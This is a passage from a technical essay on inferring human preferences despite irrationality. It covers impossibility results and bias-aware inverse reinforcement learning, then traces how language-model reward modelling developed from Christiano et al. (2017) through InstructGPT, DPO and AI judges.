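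Any explanation that gets the behavior right contains a program for it, since running the explanation's planner on its reward function outputs $\pi$. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. The degenerate pairs come close to this minimum. Given a program for $\pi$, the indifferent pair adds only a one-line planner that returns $\pi$ and a reward function that is always zero. The perfectly rational pair adds a one-line reward function that assigns 1 to the action $\pi$ takes and 0 to the rest, and a one-line planner that picks the action with the highest reward.

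Reversing an explanation also adds little complexity. If we negate every reward in the correct reward function and make the correct planner treat low rewards as it used to treat high ones, the behavior stays the same and the program grows by a few characters at most. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the correct explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring a language in which steps such as negating a number or finding a maximum are short. That seems fair, since building the answer into the language would only hide the assumption. They also considered complexity measures that count running time, but these don't exclude indifference either, because a planner that ignores rewards runs as fast as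 the policy.

They also argue that an explanation people would accept as reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify how strong each bias is and where it applies. For instance, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would also have to specify what counts as a mistake, and cultures differ on this and individuals change their minds. The claim about length is a conjecture, and the argument for it is mostly qualitative, but the negative result does not depend on it. Even if the reasonable explanation were exactly as short as the degenerate ones, simplicity could not decide between them, and the reversed explanation would still be one of the candidates.

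### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Observing behavior cannot supply these beliefs, a point they connect with Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. People must already share some of these assumptions, because they constantly judge what others want and when others act irrationally, and their judgments often agree.

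One possible solution is to look at how a person reaches a decision as well as what they decide. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with a full house, and only a particular pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat her. Bob has played very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out that he probably doesn't hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he does hold them. The two reward functions are negatives of each other, and both explain the call. If we could read her reasoning, we would see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would still have to assume which process in her head represents the chance of winning.

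Shah and colleagues tested a weak assumption, that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. This prevents an observer from inventing a new planner for every task, but it is not enough alone. Someone who maximizes $r$ in every task also minimizes $-r$ in every task, so the observer cannot rule out that the person's reward is $-r$ and that they consistently act against it. Shah and colleagues therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

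Assuming that people are close to optimal rules out perverse explanations of their behavior, but it can also make mistakes look like preferences. In the cigarette table, the explanation closest to optimal is perfect rationality, under which the smoker simply wants to smoke. The more strongly a method favors optimality, the more it resembles revealed preference. Known rewards avoid this problem, if they can be obtained.

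### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues represented the unknown planner with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate the repeated updates an exact planner uses to work out values. On a grid, each layer passes value from a square to its neighbors and keeps the value of the best move. Because every step is differentiable, a researcher can fit either the network or the rewards to observed behavior while holding the other fixed.

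When rewards are known for some grids, the algorithm fits the network to 7,000 of them, then uses it to infer the demonstrator's rewards on 1,000 others. When no rewards are known, it first trains the network on 7,000 simulated optimal demonstrators, and so assumes that the real demonstrator is near-optimal. It then infers initial rewards for the real demonstrator and finally adjusts the network and rewards together.

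Shah and colleagues tried both algorithms on twelve simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids. Six made no random errors: an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, and two planners, one overconfident and one underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were the same planners with random errors added. The researchers scored each inferred reward function by planning optimally with it and measuring how much true reward the plan earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging their full results by type of demonstrator gives the following.

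| Method | No random errors | Random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimal choice | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to assume Boltzmann choice | 75% | 85% |
| Network fitted using known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network and rewards fitted together | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner assuming near-optimal choice | 96% | 48% |

Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, the two algorithms that learned the planner scored 89.5% and 86.4%, against 79.7% for assuming a Boltzmann planner and 67.0% for assuming an optimal one. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the network's inaccuracy mattered much more than this benefit. The results for demonstrators without random errors support that conclusion. For these demonstrators, learning the bias gained nothing on average over assuming optimality in the same network, while exact planning gained nine points without modeling any bias.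 Shah and colleagues suspect that ignoring the bias did little harm because, in these grids, an observer who sees the demonstrator eventually reach the best square learns where it is, and going there earns almost all the reward.

The conclusion doesn't hold for noisy demonstrators, where the wrong assumption about noise did far more damage than the network. The exact planner scored 48%, about as badly as the network that assumed optimal choice, presumably because both treated random slips as deliberate.

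A further test shows how much the method depended on assuming near-optimality. When Shah and colleagues alternated between adjusting the network and adjusting the rewards, the average score was 85% if the network had first learned from optimal demonstrators and −4% if it had not, so the rewards inferred without that training were worthless. Yet on new grids the two versions predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves about equally well, with accuracies of 62.8% and 63.0%. When they adjusted network and rewards at once, omitting the initial training on optimal demonstrators raised prediction accuracy from 64% to 72% but lowered the average score from 86% to 3%. As the impossibility theorem would lead one to expect, a system can reproduce behavior well with inferred rewards that bear no relation to what the demonstrator wants.

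### Mistakes that reveal more than perfect choice

The simulations in *Human irrationality* suggest that a bias can also help, provided the observer knows exactly what the bias is.

The equation for $V(s)$ given earlier is the Bellman equation. *Human irrationality* changes one part of it at a time to produce eight kinds of imperfect planner. Besides those already described, they include an optimist, who multiplies the probability of each outcome by $e^{\omega v}$, where $v$ is the outcome's value, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. With $\omega = 1$, the optimist treats an even chance of getting 1 rather than 0 as a 73% chance. Another planner cares about the best single moment of an experience instead of the sum of all its moments, which is a version of what psychologists call duration neglect.

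These planners have to be simulated, since nobody can choose a real person's biases or check an inference against that person's true reward function. Each of the 20 main test environments had ten states and two actions. Each action led at random to one of two next states. Three of the states each carried a reward of one of four sizes, giving $4^3 = 64$ candidate reward functions. The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and computed the exact Bayesian update. Performance was the log loss, $-\log P(\theta^* \mid \xi)$, where $\theta^*$ is the true reward function and $\xi$ the observed path. Lower is better, and an observer who ignores the behavior and keeps a uniform prior scores 4.16, because it gives $\theta^*$ a probability of 1/64.

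At 30 steps, seven of the eight kinds of imperfect planner had at least one setting that let the observer infer the reward function better than perfectly rational behavior did. The exception was the planner with distorted gains and losses. This comparison uses each bias at its most helpful setting, and many other settings, especially the extreme ones, made inference worse. The result therefore shows that a bias can be informative, but not that biased people usually are.

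A single choice shows why. Suppose one action is worth $\theta$, a positive whole number, and the other is worth 0. A rational person always takes the first action, so their behavior is the same for every $\theta$. A Boltzmann chooser with $\beta = 1$ takes it 73% of the time when $\theta = 1$, 88% when $\theta = 2$ and 95% when $\theta = 3$. Given enough choices, an observer can infer $\theta$ from the frequency of mistakes, but only if they know $\beta$, because the choices alone determine just the product of $\beta$ and $\theta$.

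Short-sightedness can similarly help an observer infer what a person values. In a simulated merging task, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they valued speed. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot. An observer who knew the planning horizon had to infer which of four possible weights the driver placed on speed. The observer's prior alone gave a log loss of 1.386. Watching the seven-step driver reduced this only to 1.383, while watching the three-step driver reduced it to 0.690.

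### What a wrong model costs

When the observer wrongly assumed the Boltzmann rule, the results in *Human irrationality* were often far worse, and sometimes worse than keeping the prior. This can happen because a wrong model can make the observer confident in the wrong reward function. An observer who gives the true reward function a probability of 0.1% has a log loss of 6.9, compared with 4.16 for one who keeps the prior.

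The short-sighted planner described earlier walks straight to a small reward nearby. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule also assumes that the planner considered the far reward, and so infers that the far reward cannot be much larger. Longer observation strengthens this mistake, because the observer counts every similar trip as further evidence.

A roughly correct model of the bias avoids much of the damage. In many of the simulations, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still did better than one who assumed the Boltzmann rule. So did an observer who mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, modeling a fixed planning horizon as steep discounting or the reverse. However, an observer needs a precise model to learn more from biased behavior than from rational behavior.

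An easier repair is to keep the Boltzmann rule and fit $\beta$. Ghosal and colleagues argue briefly that too high a value does more harm than too low a one. Suppose a person picks an option worth $\Delta$ less to them than the best one. Under the true reward function, the Boltzmann rule gives this choice a probability of at most $e^{-\beta\Delta}$. With $\Delta = 2$, this limit is 0.14 at $\beta = 1$ but 0.00005 at $\beta = 5$, so a single mistake can nearly rule out the true reward function. If the person always chooses perfectly, a low $\beta$ still leaves the true reward function among those that fit best, and only makes the observer less confident.

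Ghosal and colleagues tested this repair on simulated demonstrators with known biases. They scored each inference by its regret, scaled so that 0 means the resulting plan is as good as one made with the true reward function and 1 means it is no better than random. For demonstrators who were both short-sighted and fixated on peak moments, regret was 0.37 with $\beta = 1$, 0.11 with a fitted $\beta$ and 0.05 with an exact model of both biases. Each figure has an error of about 0.1, so the fitted $\beta$ did roughly as well as the exact model.

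Fitting $\beta$ did not help with optimistic demonstrators. Under strong optimism, no reward function made the Boltzmann rule resemble the behavior, and all of them fitted about equally badly. Extreme short-sightedness was also a problem, because nearly every reward function fitted well. A good fit therefore does not guarantee that the inferred reward is right.

The effect of a person's bias also depends on the kind of feedback they give. A person who misunderstands how a robot moves will give poor demonstrations, but the misunderstanding doesn't affect how they compare two finished trajectories. Short-sightedness affects both, since a rater may give too little weight to what happens late in a clip. Fitting $\beta$ improved inference from short-sighted comparisons, but even an exact model recovered the reward over a narrower range of discounting than it did from demonstrations. In a study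 where seven people gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls, fitting $\beta$ improved what the system learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly.

### How much small errors matter

Nobody will ever have an exact model of human behavior, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found a case where it does not and a condition under which it does. They measure model error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the ratio of each choice's true probability to its probability under the model, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the person's choices. The divergence is zero when the model is exact.

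In the bad case, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter $\theta$ describes their taste: near 0 they like small numbers, and near 1 they like large ones. An observer sees them pick 0.9, assumes the Boltzmann rule and infers a high $\theta$. But suppose that when $\theta$ is below 0.001, the person becomes a billion times more likely to pick a number in a window one trillionth wide around 0.9. This quirk affects fewer than one choice in a thousand, so the observer's model is almost perfect, yet a pick inside the window is overwhelming evidence that the person likes small numbers.

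Hong and colleagues prove that such a quirk exists for any dataset whenever actions are continuous. They consider it unlikely in practice, because the quirk must fall exactly on the choices the observer happens to see, and people's biases do not depend on which choices are observed.

Their positive result excludes such quirks by requiring that the logarithm of each choice's probability, seen as a function of the reward parameters, curve downward everywhere by at least some amount $c$. In plain terms, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward of chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

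$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big],$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred parameters, and $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the true and assumed policies. The average squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model.

The constant $2/c$ can be large. For a choice between two options at $\beta = 1$, the curvature is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 when the options are equally good but only 0.045 when they differ by 3. If gaps that large can occur, $2/c$ is at least 44, and a model error of 0.01 allows an error of about 0.67 in the inferred gap. Hong and colleagues also bound the model error that results from particular biases, and those limits are looser still. With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, if a person's discount factor is 0.98 and the observer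 assumes it is 0.99, the limit on the KL divergence is 200. Their theorem is better read as a guarantee against sudden collapse than as an estimate of the error. A shrinking upper limit also doesn't by itself ensure that every improvement to the model helps, although they say that better models will steadily improve the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues' experiments partly fill that gap. In grid worlds and Lunar Lander, small errors in the model of the human went with small errors in the inferred reward. The demonstrators in these tests had false beliefs about their controls, discounted future rewards too steeply or were still learning the game. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, where the unknown parameter was the position of the landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who assumed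 expert play misread where they were heading. As the researchers mixed more of the players' actual behavior into the assumed model, the inferred position became more accurate, with no sign of a sudden failure.

The earlier smoker's choices imply a total pull of 2.9 toward smoking, and subtracting a craving of 4 leaves a reward gap of −1.1. An observer who estimates the craving at 3.5 infers a gap of −0.6, which is too small in magnitude but has the right sign. An observer who estimates it at 2 infers +0.9, gets the sign wrong, and buys the smoker cigarettes. Any error in the estimated craving produces an error of the same size in the inferred gap. The sign is right only if the estimate exceeds 2.9.

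### A correct model can still leave the reward ambiguous

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that when people discount hyperbolically, important uncertainty about the reward remains even if the planner is known exactly and data is unlimited.

Skalse and Abate give the example of a person who can buy a gym membership or go home. After buying it, the person can exercise or go home, and exercising brings benefits later. Suppose the person is naive and divides the value of anything $t$ steps away by $1+t$. They assign the rewards in the top row below. The bottom row is another set of rewards constructed to produce the same behavior.

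| Person | Buying | Exercising | Afterward | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to be fit | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Likes having a membership | 1 | 2 | −6 | 0 |

At the start, the person who wants to be fit values buying the membership at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once they own it, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. The person who likes having a membership also values buying it at 1, but does not expect to exercise, because at the start they value the session at 2/2 − 6/3 = −1. Once they own the membership, they value exercising at 2 − 6/2 = −1, so they go home too. Both people compare the same numbers at each step, so they behave identically even with Boltzmann noise, and observing them for longer would not distinguish them.

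Without discounting, exercising brings the first person a total of 13, so a helper who favors the patient view should get them to the gym. For the second person the total is −3, and the best plan is to buy the membership and never use it. An observer who wrongly assumed no discounting would reach the second conclusion for both people, because the observer would take their dislike of exercising at face value.

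Skalse and Abate prove that the problem in the gym example extends to nearly every environment in which episodes must end. Suppose a person's discounting over the first step differs from that of an exponential discounter with factor $\gamma$. Then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behavior but has a different best plan under $\gamma$. The problem doesn't arise when the person discounts exponentially by the same $\gamma$ as the plan, because the value differences that drive the person's choices then also determine the best plan.

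The result applies to one environment at a time and allows any reward for any step. Evans and colleagues gave each restaurant a single value, which is much more restrictive, and restrictions like that can exclude the odd alternatives. Again, the missing information comes from an assumption about what people are likely to want.

### What has to come from outside the behavior

The pessimistic and optimistic theorems do not conflict, because they make different assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who knows nothing about the planner and show that the observer can't learn what is missing from behavior alone. Hong and colleagues consider an observer whose model is already close to the truth, and assume that the correct model would single out one reward function. The simulations in *Human irrationality* that did worse than the prior are also consistent with these theorems.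 The Boltzmann rule is not close to the truth for a strongly short-sighted person, so a limit proportional to the model error permits a large error in the inferred reward.

It is hard to tell whether a model is close. The KL divergence in the positive theorem compares true and assumed behavior at the person's true reward function, which nobody knows. Comparing the model's predictions with observed choices is not a substitute, as the cigarette table shows.

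In the more encouraging experiments, the researchers always had this information from another source. They wrote the reward functions for the simulations. The Lunar Lander players were trying to reach a pad whose position the researchers knew. Ghosal and colleagues told people which colored squares to favor before fitting $\beta$. One can therefore learn a person's biases from tasks with known goals and use them to interpret behavior when the goal is unknown.

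That step relies on the biases staying the same from one task to another. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably use different rules of thumb for different tasks. Similarly, in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations of optimistic demonstrators, the best value of $\beta$ changed with the reward function, so a value fitted to one did not carry over well to another. The step also relies on people adopting the goal they are given. That is reasonable for colored squares, but an experimenter cannot assign a smoker a known desire to quit and then measure how often the smoker gives in to the craving.

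## What language-model reward modeling kept, 2017–2026

In 2017, the year Armstrong and Mindermann published their impossibility result, Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots on people's comparisons of short clips. They modeled human rationality with one formula and one correction for raters' errors. OpenAI researchers applied the formula to text in 2019. They kept it in later papers but dropped the correction, relying on hiring, training and supervision to deal with the errors.

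### One formula and one correction

The 2017 reward model assigns a reward to every moment of a clip, and a clip's score is the total. If two clips have totals $S_1$ and $S_2$, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is $P(1) = \sigma(S_1 - S_2)$. Training adjusts the network to minimize a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. For one comparison the loss is

$$-\mu_1 \log P(1) - \mu_2 \log P(2).$$

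If the rater picked the first clip, $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$, so the loss is small when the network gives that choice a high probability. Raters could also call the clips equally good, which sets both weights to one half, so the loss is lowest when the totals are equal. When raters said they couldn't compare two clips, the researchers left the pair out of the data.

The correction was the 10% lapse rate, which Christiano and colleagues justified by arguing that people's chance of making an error does not fall to zero even when two clips differ enormously. They report that this and several other modifications helped in early experiments. But their published ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time, never remove the lapse rate. The ablations also used simulated raters who never chose the clip with less reward, so there were no errors for the lapse rate to account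 for. The paper therefore doesn't establish how much the correction helped, or whether 10% was the right figure.

Christiano and colleagues come closest to the planners of Evans and colleagues in a footnote. They note that adding up rewards without discounting could be read as assuming that the rater doesn't care when things happen within a clip. They call explicit discounting, or inferring the person's discount function, "reasonable choices", but they tried neither. This probably mattered little for clips of one or two seconds.

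The formula also assumes that raters judge only what happens in the clip. In the driving game Enduro, where the player scores by passing other cars, raters tended to favor any progress toward passing one. They may have been judging what would probably happen after the clip, but the formula counts their preference as reward earned within it. Even if this was a mistake, it was useful, because the system trained on these judgments outperformed a standard system trained on the game's own score. The standard system rarely discovered how to pass cars by random exploration.

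Quality control was light. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and answered a typical question in three to five seconds. On the robotics tasks, their answers were at least half as efficient as the simulated raters' and sometimes equally efficient. On the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues suspected that mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and uneven labeling rates explained some of the shortfall. But the loss pooled all the answers without accounting for who gave them.

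### The lapse rate disappears

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this approach to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The model continued passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and it summarized news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit. Raters saw four candidate texts and picked the best. For a prompt $x$, candidates $y_0$ to $y_3$ and a chosen text $y_b$, the loss is

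$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

This is the Boltzmann rule for four options with $\beta = 1$. It has no lapse rate, although three of the 2017 authors, Christiano, Brown and Amodei, also worked on this paper. The paper doesn't comment on the omission. The question of discounting within a clip no longer arises either, because the reward model gives the whole text a single score. A rater might still pay more attention to the start of a text than to its end, but the loss cannot represent that.

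The raters often disagreed. The figures below give the probability that two raters picked the same text out of four, for the cheerful continuations and the Reddit summaries.

| Pair of judges | Cheerful continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two people choosing at random | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

These figures come from an appendix. The main text describes the 38% and 46% as agreement between authors and raters, which appears to be a mistake. Either way, the raters agreed with each other and with the authors much less often than the authors agreed among themselves.

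Scale AI, the company that supplied the freelance raters, estimated each rater's reliability, but these estimates did not enter the loss. It mixed in benchmark questions on which several trusted raters had agreed, kept a running estimate of how well each rater answered them, and removed those who did poorly. The loss gave equal weight to every answer from the remaining raters. In principle, the benchmark answers could also have been used to estimate a separate $\beta$ for each rater, which would have given careful raters more influence.

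Asking raters to choose between texts also removed differences in how they used a rating scale, so researchers didn't have to model those differences. In an earlier version, raters scored each text from 1 to 10. Ziegler and colleagues found that two good raters often used the scale differently, and that scores drifted as the raters got used to the model's changing output. If one rater gives two texts a 6 and an 8 while another gives them a 3 and a 7, their scores differ, but both prefer the second text.

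Raters choosing among four texts must still weigh accuracy, coverage and grammar against one another, and honest raters can weigh them differently. Ziegler and colleagues doubted that collecting more labels and averaging them would resolve all the practical difficulties. They suggested less ambiguous questions, such as asking raters to describe what is wrong with a summary.

The summarization models in "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers thought this might be partly because raters checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. They described a mismatch between the quality they wanted the model to learn and what the raters had evaluated. One possible response was a richer model of the raters' rationality, but the next paper, "Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" (2020), instead changed how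 the researchers worked with raters.

### Training the raters

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to Reddit summaries with larger models and a dataset of 64,832 comparisons. Raters now compared two summaries at a time, so the loss takes the form that later became standard:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the summary the rater preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. There is no lapse rate, no term for the individual rater and no term for bias.

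The researchers put their effort into the raters instead. They first did many comparisons themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few early hires and wrote instructions. New raters were paid to train on a shared set of examples. For some examples, the researchers immediately showed them which summary they had chosen and why. The researchers kept only the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Afterward, 10–20% of each rater's tasks came from a shared pool so that the researchers could compare raters. The researchers fired the lowest performers. They also answered raters' questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video call.

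Some of these procedures address problems that a richer rationality model might have addressed. Stiennon and colleagues required raters to write down what they took each summary to mean before showing them the original post. Someone who has read the post knows what an ambiguous summary is supposed to say and may not notice the ambiguity, whereas the summary's intended reader has only the summary. An IRL researcher might instead have given the rater a belief model to represent this difference in knowledge.

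The researchers also collected information about reliability that the loss doesn't use. Raters marked their preference on a 9-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. The loss records only which summary won, so a hesitant choice counts as much as an emphatic one. For each rater, the researchers estimated the confidence level at which they expected the rater to agree with them 80% of the time. They used answers that met these thresholds to choose between finished reward models.

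### What agreement rates can reveal

Stiennon and colleagues estimate that raters agreed with researchers 73% of the time (±3 points) on average over the training data, where guessing would give 50%. Raters agreed with one another 72% of the time. On the subset of summaries that researchers had labeled most heavily, raters matched researchers 77% of the time, while researchers matched each other 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers who had discussed the comparisons agreed about 95% of the time, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from differing standards rather than carelessness.

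We can't tell from these figures whether the logistic rule describes the raters. Suppose that all comparisons are equally hard and that raters err independently, each choosing the better summary with probability $p$. Two raters then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 72% agreement implies that $p$ is about 0.83. Under the logistic rule, this corresponds to a reward gap of 1.6. A rater who always recognizes the better summary but answers at random a third of the time would also choose it 83% of the time, so the agreement rate can't be used to distinguish errors on close calls from lapses.

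When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common answer of three raters on the same comparison, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If $p = 0.83$ for both raters and researchers, we would expect 78%. If raters had instead been unanimous on some pairs and guessing on the rest, a majority vote would not have helped. So a good part of the raters' error was independent and averaged out, as the formula assumes. Stiennon and colleagues nevertheless collected only one answer for most comparisons, to cover as many comparisons as possible.

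A preference shared by all raters would not average out. If all raters favored longer summaries, for instance, they would agree more often, and the higher agreement rate would make the data look better.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that discarding doubtful data generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence answers were less useful than confident ones, but including them still helped. Leaving out raters who agreed less with others did not help either.

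This makes sense if errors are independent noise, because an answer that is right 65% of the time still carries some information. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, so discarding half of it would lower accuracy by roughly that much unless the remaining answers were good enough to compensate. The result is much weaker evidence about systematic bias. Accuracy here presumably means success in predicting raters' answers, so a reward model that reproduces a shared error scores well. Filters based on confidence and agreement would also keep an error that most raters make confidently.

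### Ranking answers for InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost any request a user might type. The resulting models, called InstructGPT, were forerunners of ChatGPT. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and every pair in a ranking became a comparison, giving 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. The loss is the same logistic one, averaged over the $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs from a ranking of $K$ answers:

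$$-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The pairs from one ranking are not independent. A rater who misreads the best of nine answers and ranks it last gets eight pairs wrong through one mistake. The loss treats these as eight separate mistakes, although the averaging limits their total weight. Ouyang and colleagues had a related problem in training, where the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data when they shuffled all the pairs together. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together, which changed the training procedure but not the choice rule.

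The treatment of ties also became simpler. The interface encouraged raters to mark answers of similar quality as ties, but the researchers dropped these pairs before training. In 2017, a tie had trained the network to score the two clips about equally.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. The researchers compared candidates' rankings and flags for sensitive passages with their own, and graded the answers candidates wrote to delicate prompts. The approximate cutoffs were 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The researchers also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about, and made the final selection subjectively.

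The selected raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, hired from the same suppliers without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). These figures give no sign that screening increased agreement, and its main purpose was to find people who were sensitive to harmful content. The paper doesn't establish that both groups judged equally difficult material, so the difference isn't enough to conclude that screening made raters less consistent.

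An experiment by Ouyang and colleagues comes close to testing whether a rater-specific term would have been worthwhile. They divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the held-out group 69.6%. The difference of about three points suggests that individual tastes mattered somewhat but most of what the models learned was shared across raters. Since all the raters had passed the same screening and read the same instructions, the difference might be larger in a more varied population.

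The raters' instructions also affected what their choices meant. When labeling the training data, raters were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they were told to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that is what the researchers "really care about". A rater who preferred a helpful but inaccurate answer during training may have been following instructions. Raters also had to guess what the user wanted from the prompt alone, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses could be wrong. Training with this loss treats every such choice as a noisy report of a single reward function.

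### The choice model inside the policy

Researchers had previously trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning to train a policy to score well on it. In 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which combines the two steps. It keeps the logistic rule and builds it into the loss that trains the policy.

The method starts from the objective that the earlier papers used for reinforcement learning. The policy $\pi$ should maximize

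$$r(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

on average, where $\rho$ is the language model before this stage of training. The second term is a penalty for making a reply more likely than $\rho$ did, and its average is $\lambda$ times the KL divergence between the two models. The KL coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. It was 0.05 in the main runs of Stiennon and colleagues and 0.02 in those of Ouyang and colleagues. As Ziegler and colleagues had already noted, the best policy for this objective has the form

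$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy starts with the old probabilities and raises those of high-reward replies.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

The last term would be very hard to compute, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply. But it is the same for two replies to the same prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the logistic rule gives the DPO loss:

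$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\rho(y_w \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\rho(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

No separate reward model appears in it. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the other. The difference in log ratios is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, so the implied reward gap is 0.14 and the implied chance that a rater picks the preferred reply is 53%. An implied chance of 88% would require the relative odds of the two replies to change by a factor of about 485 million. A reply's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments, so a change this large requires an average factor of only about 1.1 per fragment over 200 fragments.

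Rafailov and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\lambda$, as the three earlier OpenAI papers do. This can be confusing, because $\beta$ now appears inside $\sigma$, where the rationality coefficient would go. In DPO, the developer chooses $\beta$ to control how far the policy moves from its starting point. This $\beta$ does not measure how reliably people choose, and the loss still assumes a rationality coefficient of 1.

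The two coefficients interact. If raters in fact choose with a rationality coefficient of $\beta$, the learned reward is $\beta r$, and the best policy is proportional to $\rho\, e^{\beta r/\lambda}$. Raters with $\beta = 2$ and a KL coefficient of 0.1 therefore lead to the same policy as raters with $\beta = 1$ and a KL coefficient of 0.05. A developer who tunes $\lambda$ until the results look good also compensates for the raters' average reliability, but a single $\lambda$ cannot compensate for differences in reliability between raters or questions.

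The same relation holds for the separate reward models of Stiennon and Ouyang, who shifted the scores to set the zero point but did not rescale them. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to a standard spread, which removed most of the effect of overall reliability.

DPO adds no lapse rate, rater-specific term or bias term to the logistic rule. For summarization, Rafailov and colleagues used comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, so their data reflected those raters' screening and training as well as their errors.

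| Work | Raters' task | Choice rule in the loss | Lapse rate | Rater or bias term | Agreement among raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Pick the better of two clips | Logistic | 10% | None | Not given |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Pick the best of four texts | Boltzmann, four options | None | None | 38% and 46% (chance: 25%) |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Compare two summaries | Logistic | None | None | 72% (chance: 50%) |
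| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Rank four to nine answers | Logistic, for each pair | None | None | 72.6% (chance: 50%) |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | None new for summaries | Logistic, in the policy's loss | None | None | Not applicable |

### AI judges and rubrics

For Llama 2 (2023), Meta's raters marked how much better the preferred answer was, and Meta added a term to the loss that required a larger reward gap when they marked a big difference. Meta removed this term for Llama 3 (2024), reporting that it helped less as the amount of data grew. Lambert's 2026 textbook still treats the plain logistic loss as canonical.

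Language models now often replace people as raters. For constitutional AI (2022), Anthropic had a language model choose the less harmful of two answers according to written principles, then trained a reward model on those choices and human judgments of helpfulness. DeepSeek used a similar method for helpfulness in its R1 work (*Nature*, 2025), with another DeepSeek model as the judge. DeepSeek asked the judge about each pair four times, varied which answer came first, averaged the results and kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset.

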